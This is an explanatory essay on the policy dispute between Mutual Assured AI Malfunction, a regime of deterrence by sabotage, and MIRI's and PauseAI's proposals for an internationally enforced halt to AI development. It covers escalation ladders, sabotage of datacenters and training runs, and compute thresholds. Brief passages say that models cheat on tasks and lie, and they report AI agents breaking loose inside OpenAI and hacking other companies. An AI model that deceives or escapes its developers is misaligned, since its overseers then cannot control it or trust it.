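# Deterrence by Sabotage or an Enforced Halt: The Dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

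## What is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and who opposes it?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a deterrence regime in which a state that seeks dominance through artificial intelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in a March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, at the time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* divides their strategy into deterrence between states (MAIM), nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups) and national competitiveness.

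Some people who share the authors' alarm instead want an internationally enforced halt to AI development that advances toward superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty for such a halt, and the campaign group PauseAI asks for something similar. The two camps disagree about whether threats of sabotage can deter states and whether anyone could verify and enforce either arrangement.

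### Superintelligence and intelligence recursion

Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), Hendrycks distinguished it from artificial general intelligence, which some people define as AI that can do the intellectual work of a typical person. A superintelligence would outdo the world's experts at weapons research, AI research and running a business.

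*Superintelligence Strategy* presents an intelligence recursion as the most worrying route. This is fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs design the next generation, unlike current research, where AI only helps people. In the paper's example, a developer has one AI that does research as well as the best humans and runs 10,000 copies of it at once. If the copies make research only ten times faster, a decade of progress fits into a year. Tenfold is a modest speedup for so many extra researchers, and it leaves room for bottlenecks such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

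Two policy researchers, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that any state could pull decisively ahead, because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center, answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, that a recursion could carry one country to superintelligence and leave the rest far behind. With the tenfold speedup, a country that started its recursion three months before a rival would make thirty months of ordinary progress before the rival could start its own.

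The speedup in that calculation is an assumption, but deterrence may only require that governments take it seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. A state that dismissed the possibility would be risking its security on all of them being wrong.

### How the threat is supposed to work

If a state starts a recursion, reaches superintelligence and keeps control of the system, it can use the system for weapons research, and its rivals' nuclear forces may stop protecting them. Hendrycks gave Frazier, the podcast's host, two examples: AI that makes the oceans transparent enough to find submarines, and a missile shield good enough to blunt a counterattack. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances. If the state loses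 control, the system endangers everyone, including the state's allies.

So the rivals have a reason to stop the project before anyone knows the outcome. The argument does not cover every dangerous capability. The great powers worry about an AI with expert knowledge of viruses mainly because terrorists might obtain it, and Hendrycks expects that worry to push them to cooperate.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals also have the means to sabotage AI projects. Frontier datacenters are too big and too hot to build underground easily, most AI laboratories have weak security against a determined state, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. A government that foresees sabotage should then conclude that a bid for dominance will probably fail, and hold back. Critics of MAIM attack this last inference hardest.

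*Superintelligence Strategy* calls attacks that would disable an AI project "maiming attacks" and arranges the possible responses on an escalation ladder. The ladder runs from covert sabotage through overt cyberattacks to physical ("kinetic") attacks, and then to broader hostilities that threaten assets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the other side a chance to back down at each one. It also lets a state that does not know how well the milder measures will work find out by trying them first.

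A deterring state starts up the escalation ladder when a rival crosses a red line, the act that the state has said will trigger its response. Hendrycks's usual example is a recursion, in which thousands of AIs do AI research on their own. The race continues as long as no one crosses that line. Hendrycks told Frazier that companies would not halt voluntarily, and that states could keep competing over robots, drones and chips.

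*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states must work to keep this arrangement stable. It recommends that they make their escalation ladders clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a warning for the start of a war. It also recommends putting datacenters far from cities, an idea Hendrycks took from the Cold War, when nuclear planners moved from targeting cities to targeting military bases. Finally, it recommends transparency between rivals, with inspections eventually replacing some spying.

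Their oddest request is that states refrain from hardening their AI projects against attack. The deterrence is meant to be mutual, and nobody can deter a project that nobody can reach. Hendrycks argued on the podcast that securing American laboratories against a superpower's spies would take many years, sacrifice the country's competitiveness and make the standoff less stable. The precedent offered was the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another inspect from the air what they might have kept hidden. Yet the nonproliferation part of the same strategy calls for governments to guard the weights of AI models (the numbers that make up a trained system) like classified intelligence. Together, the two requests require security that stops a terrorist group but still lets a superpower in, which is hard to get right.

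### A forecast and a policy

MAIM is both a forecast and a policy. The forecast is that states will threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects whether or not anyone advises them to. The policy is that governments should strengthen the resulting standoff and make it more orderly. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed by MAIM's proponents, includes both within a few lines, predicting that MAIM will "become the default regime" and urging the United States to expand its capacity for cyberattack. The Center's advocacy arm, CAIS AF, described the paper as "not a theoretical exercise" and asked policymakers to act on it.

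*Superintelligence Strategy* uses "default" to mean the condition that states will reach by following their own interests, without a treaty. In March 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier that the account described "where the world might be at later". He said that China was not yet talking in these terms, and that governments would come to think this way once they believed that AI could become very powerful within years.

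What states already do gives the forecast some support. Intelligence services routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe, and they need little excuse to include AI. But in April 2025, David Abecassis of MIRI asked why, if states have such strong reasons to stop one another, nobody had seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Hendrycks would presumably answer that leaders had not yet recognized the stakes. That may be right, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because a year without sabotage fits it about as well as a year with it.

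Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing the forecast from the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if states are going to threaten sabotage anyway, the risk of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence, and critics are unfair to blame a policy meant to reduce that risk. But the policy could fail even if the forecast is true. This is roughly Abecassis's view. He thinks the paper describes the strategic situation correctly, but that the deterrence it recommends would probably be neither effective nor stable.

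### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. Hendrycks told Frazier that the acronym was largely meant "to allude to" MAD. He also compared MAIM to the restraint that keeps China and the United States from taking down each other's power grids, which also rests on mutual vulnerability.

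Under MAD, both sides already have the weapons and threaten to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM, rivals act to keep a dangerous system from being built. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and liken it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. (The TIME op-ed blurs this distinction by warning that a destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation".) They conclude that MAIM, unlike MAD, does not depend on a force that can survive a first strike. They also conclude that it does not depend on attribution, because a government that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason to hesitate even if it would never learn who was responsible.

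But preemption has its own drawback. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas a state that plans to act preemptively must judge how close another country's unfinished AI project is to the red line.

The two regimes also have different standards of success. People credit MAD with helping to prevent nuclear war for most of a century. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM needs to hold for "some years", until states can move to something easier to verify. The minimal form of MAIM needs no new treaty, though they say the more stable forms would include verification and enforcement.

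### The advocates of a halt

MIRI has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for longer than almost anyone. *The Problem* states its position that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments step in to halt development. In May 2025 the small Technical Governance Team that does MIRI's policy work published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The agenda favors building, and later using, an "off switch", the technical and legal machinery for stopping AI development everywhere. Another of the four is a world of sabotage threats, which a footnote in MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the agenda likens to MAIM.

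Both camps contemplate force, but they differ over its purpose. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, and wrote that the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium. Such a strike would sit near the top of the MAIM ladder. But Yudkowsky's airstrike would enforce a rule that the attackers had accepted for themselves, whereas in the minimal form of MAIM each state decides alone when a rival has gone too far, and may continue its own AI work in the meantime.

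PauseAI campaigns for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign. The proposal dates from October 2024, five months before MAIM was named, so it is not a reply to Hendrycks.

The two camps agree on a lot. Both think an uncontrolled race could end in human extinction, although they put the odds differently. Hendrycks told Frazier that the chance of a catastrophe, or of things ending extremely poorly for everyone, was about even, down from perhaps 80% some years earlier. MIRI treats extinction as the outcome if nobody acts. Both camps expect states to act to stop a rival from winning. Both also reject a crash U.S. program to reach superintelligence first. Hendrycks calls a new Manhattan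 Project extremely escalatory, and MIRI considers it too dangerous to be a viable response.

### The exchange, from March 2025

*Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in early March 2025, and the Lawfare interview followed on March 20. The first reply from MIRI's side was *Refining MAIM* (2025), published on April 11, in which Abecassis tests the proposal against a checklist of conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI attached a notice that pieces in this series represent the views of their named authors and not the whole institute, so the objections are Abecassis's own. The following month's research agenda is the team's joint work.

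In an essay on September 22, Hendrycks and Khoja responded by name to Abecassis, to Wildeford and Delaney, and to a group led by Iskander Rehman from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

In November 2025 MIRI's team published its treaty text, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to dangerous advances until AI development can proceed safely. Abecassis's companion essay for MIRI, *The Coalition* (November 24, 2025), argues more strongly against deterrence than the April essay did. Abecassis considers it plausible that threats could not stop every powerful actor, because too many would believe they could win the race.

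In December 2025 Delaney, who belonged to neither camp, restated the case for MAIM in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as three claims leading to two conclusions and reviewed the grounds for each. In its 2026 summary of the four scenarios, MIRI grants that agreements on monitoring could make a sabotage regime work better but still concludes that only a global halt would be sufficient. The draft agreement appeared again that July in conference proceedings, where Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

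## Can threats of sabotage keep states from racing?

A state can deter another in two ways. Under deterrence by denial, the other state expects its action to fail, for example because the country it wants to invade has received weapons from an ally. Under deterrence by punishment, it expects penalties, such as economic sanctions, that would leave it worse off even if the action succeeded. MAIM relies mainly on denial, since the basic threat is to wreck the AI project itself. Attacks on assets unrelated to AI, at the top of the escalation ladder, are punishment.

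The checklist in Abecassis's April 2025 essay has seven conditions, which he drew from the literature on deterrence, including work by Michael Mazarr of RAND.

| Condition for deterrence | Abecassis's verdict on MAIM |
|---|---|
| A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because research can creep toward superintelligence |
| The deterring state can monitor the red line | Unlikely from a distance |
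| It can communicate the red line clearly | Not met so far: the proposal has an example but no precise line |
| Its capability to carry out the threat is credible | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably only delay a project |
| Its will to carry out the threat is credible | Uncertain for open attacks, though escalating in steps may help |
| The threatened cost outweighs the possible gain | Probably not, unless the threat grows into punishment |
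| The other state responds to costs and benefits | Unclear, because caution and fear pull in opposite directions |

### How late the red line falls

Abecassis argues that waiting for an intelligence recursion means reacting about as late as possible. In his view, an acceptable use of AI, such as letting it write software unsupervised, is only a short step from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. He adds that some people think a recursion could plausibly run too fast for a rival to notice and respond.

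Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take "months to years" to produce superintelligence, which leaves rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. If drawing the line at recursion proves too late, they say, inspections could help states commit to earlier lines, which is where Abecassis would start.

At the low end of that range, a government has little time to detect the recursion, decide what to do and climb the escalation ladder while its rival pulls further ahead.

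A recursion could also be too slow for MAIM, Delaney points out, because the leader may never get far enough ahead to frighten anyone. The argument for MAIM therefore depends on a recursion slow enough for rivals to notice but fast enough to produce a decisive lead. Delaney thinks "months to years" probably fits.

Even a small chance of a very fast recursion could make the standoff less stable. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a government with ambiguous evidence that its rival is close to a breakthrough. It can wait for better information and risk permanent domination, or attack at once and risk having misread a harmless project. The rival understands this choice, so it has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this could happen, but they blame the race rather than MAIM, as they do for other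 risks of escalation.

### Approaching the line in small steps

A state can also approach a red line in steps so small that no single one justifies an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask where China would draw the line if the United States progressed gradually toward superintelligence.

Abecassis expects AI research to advance this way whether or not anyone plans it, because the help AI gives researchers grows smoothly. He also sees no easy way to move the line back to the capabilities that make a recursion possible. A model that programs better than its predecessors is probably better at AI research too, so a lot of ordinary development would cross the line. Even the developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at, say, finding software vulnerabilities, and they can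 extend its abilities after training.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise lines announced in advance. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Laws that use vague words like "reasonable" also constrain people. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that some thresholds are too vague to be useful, and give "AGI" as an example. They would have states begin with an ambiguous line and use continuing talks to clarify how they would respond to specific developments. If the talks failed, an early and limited act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

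The comparison with cyberattacks only partly answers the objection. Everyone would notice a blackout, but salami slicing may involve no single noticeable event, because a research program can become slightly more automated each month. Continuing talks are a better answer because they can keep up with the technology, but they require rivals to discuss their most sensitive projects with each other.

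Using sabotage to send a message is also hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM does not depend on attribution. A government cannot learn where a rival's red line is from an attack it cannot trace or mistakes for an equipment fault. The covert measures at the bottom of the escalation ladder are therefore the least effective way to communicate, although they are the safest to use.

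### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis concludes that each available method of sabotage would probably cause only a delay. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to the last good version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is thought to have affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over different sites and operators, and someone could turn off the power before a similar attack got very far. It would also be hard to reach enough of the hardware with missiles or drones.

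Abecassis also cites two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players take the parts of governments and other actors. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both slowed down, but neither stopped. He calls this "obviously a limited sample", but says he has yet to see a scenario in which even physical strikes halted AI development. The evidence is also weak because the outcome of such a game depends on what its designers and players already believe about sabotage.

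The RAND critics are more pessimistic still. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders do not think either country would need to. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Delaney notes that computing power is currently very centralized, and suggests a form of sabotage without explosions. China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then be unable to trust its own model for military work.

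A state also has to be willing to attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the United States could deter China from sabotaging its AI project. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that ambiguous deterrence works. If they are right and the threat covers datacenters, it protects the project that China is supposed to be able to sabotage.

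Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share the doubt. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. But they do not rule out war, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and a government might do so again if it were evident that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. A state's will to act may therefore depend on how clearly it can see that a rival has crossed the red line.

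### What a state loses if sabotage succeeds

Suppose that the capability and the will are both there. The threat still has to outweigh what a state could gain by racing. A small calculation, which is only an illustration and comes from neither side, helps to separate the arguments. Let *d* be the chance that sabotage stops the project. Let *G* be what the state gains if it wins, and *C* the extra cost it bears if sabotage stops it, both measured against restraint. The expected value of racing is then (1 − *d*)*G* − *dC*, and the threat deters the state only if

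*dC* > (1 − *d*)*G*.

Denial raises *d*. If sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten, *C* has to be more than a ninth of *G* to deter a state from racing. If it succeeds half the time, *C* has to be larger than *G*. Punishment raises *C*, and enough of it can make up for unreliable sabotage. Punishment can also lower *G* if it falls on a state that wins, though a state with a superintelligence may be hard to punish.

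Abecassis's doubts about sabotage concern *d*. If an attack only delays a project, the state can try again, so *d* has to be the chance of stopping every attempt. Sabotage with a 90 percent chance of stopping each attempt would stop three in a row only about 73 percent of the time, if the outcomes are independent. *G* could be enormous, since it includes lasting dominance and, for a state that expects its rival to race anyway, escape from subjugation. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is usually more likely to escalate than denial is.

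The RAND group (Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr), as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, objects that a state that halts its own AI development bears "essentially the same costs" as the victim of a maiming attack, because it loses the program either way. If so, *C* would be close to zero, and so would the whole left side of the inequality. Even a small chance of winning would then make racing worthwhile, however reliable the sabotage.

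This works best against a demand to give up all AI development, and MAIM requires less. A state that merely refrains from a recursion keeps its datacenters, sells AI services and goes on improving its models with people in charge. It could lose much of this in an attack. So *C* is probably well above zero, but it may still be small next to the prize Abecassis describes.

Leaders may not weigh the odds in this way. Abecassis grants, in MAIM's favor, that states are often risk-averse, and that a high chance of losing a huge investment could deter them even when the arithmetic favors racing. But fear of a rival could make leaders reckless, and a government might let private companies continue because it worries that interfering would spoil its chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's own warning that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control"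 to avoid falling behind. The threat of sabotage would probably not deter officials willing to take that risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even where it fails to deter. A rival determined to race whatever the consequences would have to spend heavily on hardening its project against attack, which would leave less for research. Threats aimed specifically at a recursion would give it a reason to choose less risky methods. If it kept hardening and refused to negotiate through several rounds of escalation, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that any state expecting this response would race regardless.

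Hardening is costly, but a state would pay for it because it also lowers *d*. Rivals may worry more about a slower project they cannot sabotage than about a faster one they can. Hardening is also not a reliable sign of aggression. Mazarr recommends it as a way to keep the peace. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and have the United States disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. In his view, MAD was stable because neither side could disarm the other, and MAIM reverses this by making vulnerability to a first strike the goal. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. A rival that believed in MAIM could see a government that took this advice as preparing a bid for dominance.

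### Delaney's estimate

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He thinks it about 70 percent likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will mount attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months. He finds the case for attacking strong, but thinks it may be psychologically and institutionally hard for China to begin unless the two countries are already fighting over Taiwan. If China does expect this loss and mounts such attacks, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that all three things happen.

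That figure is the chance that the dynamics of MAIM slow AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly by much longer. It is not the chance of a peaceful standoff, because the middle step, as Delaney defines it, requires attacks that work. The best outcome for MAIM would be a threat so convincing that nobody had to carry it out. Delaney recognizes that possibility, and says that the United States might choose not to race visibly if it expected to be the one to back down. He treats whether a standoff would then last for years as a separate question.

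Delaney multiplies the three probabilities on the assumption that the steps are "largely independent". He does not strictly need this assumption, because he states the later probabilities as conditional on the earlier steps. But two of the three estimates depend on American resolve. As he notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so a mistake about that resolve would distort both.

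### The red line in late 2026

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI coding agents had taken on a "crucial role" in AI engineering, and suggested that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle had arguably begun. A crucial role falls short of the fully autonomous research that defines a recursion, so on this description nobody has crossed Hendrycks's red line. But it is the gradual approach Abecassis predicted, with no obvious moment to object. A rival government would want to know how much of the research AIs now do without people, which it cannot learn from a phrase like "crucial role". It would also have to decide how much to tolerate.

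No government appears to have publicly threatened or attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from reaching superintelligence. Covert sabotage, if there has been any, might never become public.

Iran has attacked datacenters for other reasons. Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments. In April an Iranian general threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities (Small Wars Journal, 2026). That condition was unrelated to progress in AI. The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that datacenters are exposed, but they are poor evidence that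 a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival, because neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

The idea has supporters outside government. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by a former American official who wants the United States to consider striking Chinese datacenters to keep China from reaching AGI, and to begin preparing drills. But Mazarr sees little sign that either government thinks in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most Chinese experts do not expect a sudden and profound strategic disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they advise the United States to avoid provoking it. If these assessments are right, neither government is yet afraid enough to carry out a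 maiming attack.

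## Why do pause advocates say the race would continue, and what do they propose?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, do not want to stop AI development. They write that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress", and they do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They suggest that states might eventually build superintelligence through an intelligence recursion carried out slowly and under joint supervision.

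Pause advocates argue that mutual assured AI malfunction would slow the race without changing where it ends. States would keep competing below the red line and later cross it together. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on whether anyone will know how to control the resulting AI by then.

### Unsolved alignment

Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Scher and colleagues argue that developers cannot do this and are not on course to learn how before they build superintelligence. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train a model by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights until it performs well. Nobody can set a goal by editing those weights. Users still trick models into giving answers developers have tried to block, and models still cheat on tasks and lie. Scher and colleagues count these among the easier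 problems. The harder ones may appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

Pause advocates now have more recent examples. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. This is good evidence that a leading developer could not keep its own systems behaving as it intended. It is weaker evidence that AI would cause human extinction, which also depends on how much more capable such systems become and whether people could still stop them.

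MIRI treats extinction as the default outcome, but the argument for a halt doesn't require extinction to be that likely. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. Hendrycks puts the chance of a catastrophe much higher, at about 50 percent, so both camps consider the danger serious.

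A defender of the supervised recursion could answer that AIs would do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues, discussing AI companies' plans, grant that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. But early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and building stronger ones is more dangerous. People would also be relying on AIs whose alignment they could not confirm. Joint supervision would reduce the pressure to hurry, but the supervisors would still not know whether to trust the work.

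### What deterrence leaves out

MIRI made a related point about sabotage in its May 2025 research agenda. Even if the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other, they might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Settling the rivalry would make the world safer but would not remove the risk of misalignment.

In their agenda, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher rate the risk of losing control as medium and the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage, and both risks as low under a halt. These ratings are their own judgments, and the low ones presumably assume that states achieve a halt, which the agenda lists as difficult.

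Pause advocates say sabotage may be the default and could stall AI without any international cooperation. The regime they describe keeps AI capabilities low, so it is stricter than MAIM, which lets ordinary development continue until a recursion. They are unsure how stable it would be, partly because states might use up their methods of attack as defenses improved. They think it could turn into something better if rivals opened their projects to monitoring and dismantled some datacenters and chip factories, which would provide much of the "off switch" that MIRI wants.

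Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who later worked with Rendall, view deterrence more favorably. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they conclude that it would prevent a race, by which they mean an effort to speed up development to reach AGI first. But they doubt that it could do more than slow AI down. Algorithms and chips can improve without a giant datacenter that a rival could attack, and as they improve, developers will at some point be able to pass today's frontier without one.

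They cannot say whether the delay would make AI safer overall. It would give alignment researchers more time, but it could also encourage states to train AIs to seek power over a rival. Their conclusion is compatible with the pause advocates' complaint, because a state that slows its AI development can still reach superintelligence.

### An earlier red line

Abecassis's April 2025 essay for MIRI ends by suggesting a different kind of deterrence, with the red line moved back to the manufacture of advanced chips or to the concentration of computing power in datacenters that frontier AI requires. Abecassis thinks states could monitor these more easily than they could monitor research, and could deny them to a rival more reliably. The aim would be to forestall advanced AI altogether, though this would also delay some of its benefits. The essay only sketches the idea and gives no figure for how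 many chips would be too many, but it shows that an opponent of MAIM can still favor deterrence.

Scher and colleagues give further reasons to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a government that waits for one may notice it too late. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference (running the finished model) as well as training. Inference is harder to monitor and requires more intrusive measures. Delay also lets chips spread and gives states time to build secret facilities.

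### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose a worldwide coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. The Council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff. Other states would have reasons to join, including security and access to AI infrastructure, and could face sanctions if they refused.

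The limits on training use FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations a computer performs. The total for a training run measures its scale.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, monitoring and techniques from an approved list |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

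DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation to train as the ban would allow. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, so hobbyists would not cross it by accident. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but that is so hard to predict that they use computation as a proxy. The technical staff could authorize exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine.

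A cap on computation would not by itself limit AI abilities for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the 10²⁴ cap in a little over four years, since 3 to the power of 4.2 is about 100. A single advance can also cut the requirement sharply. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual pace.

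The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the cap from becoming useless. The restrictions are also their answer to the problem that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find in deterrence, though they require governments to police research as well as hardware.

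The agreement has no expiry date, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they are not confident it would be long enough. They leave open the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions. These might include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders could add their own requirements, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power.

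This plan ends with the safe creation of superintelligence. Both camps imagine states eventually building it together under supervision, but they disagree about what has to happen first. Under MAIM, AI keeps improving while states work out how to supervise the final step, whereas the draft agreement would stop general AI from advancing until researchers have shown that they can align it. Nobody knows how long that would take.

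Scher and colleagues also describe how governments might get there in stages, as an illustration, not a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then add secure lines between officials, confidential annual reports on the most consequential systems, and advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps. Hendrycks also wants more transparency between rivals, so a government could take the early steps without choosing between MAIM and a halt.

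Pause advocates admit that a halt would have large drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections could leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and track researchers, though Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They also warn that if the agreement starts to fail, leaders who suspect a secret project might have to choose between trusting the halt and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

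The draft may also be out of date. It states that, as of August 2025, just running existing AIs did not obviously seem likely to advance the creation of superintelligence much. If the coding agents that Rendall and colleagues describe now speed up research substantially, a halt on training would leave them in use, and by the draft's own reasoning, governments would also need to control inference.

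### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI's proposal, dated October 9, 2024, was still on its website in May 2026. It would pause the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 unless the developers could guarantee the model's safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than 10¹² parameters (weights), if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or if its developers expect it to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The FLOP limit is ten times higher than MIRI's, but the abilities test could also cover a smaller model that uses better methods. The pause would now forbid training models weaker than some that people already use.

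An international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would approve new training runs above a certain size and decide which models developers could deploy. PauseAI gives a billion parameters as an example threshold. Narrow systems, such as those that diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt. Like MIRI, PauseAI expects training to get cheaper, perhaps until a superintelligence costs a few thousand dollars. It says governments should consider limiting the publication of efficient algorithms and advances in hardware.

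PauseAI is stricter than MIRI about what should follow a pause. It says that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train a superintelligence. It would require democratic control even of a safe superintelligence, which it considers too powerful for any single company or country. PauseAI does not appear to have published a statement naming MAIM. Its proposal conflicts with letting AI development continue up to a recursion, but does not address whether threats of sabotage would work.

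### The case against a moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium for three reasons. Mutual restraint is implausible because militaries want the same capabilities that make AI hazardous. Neither side could verify that the other was holding back. And states will break a treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force.

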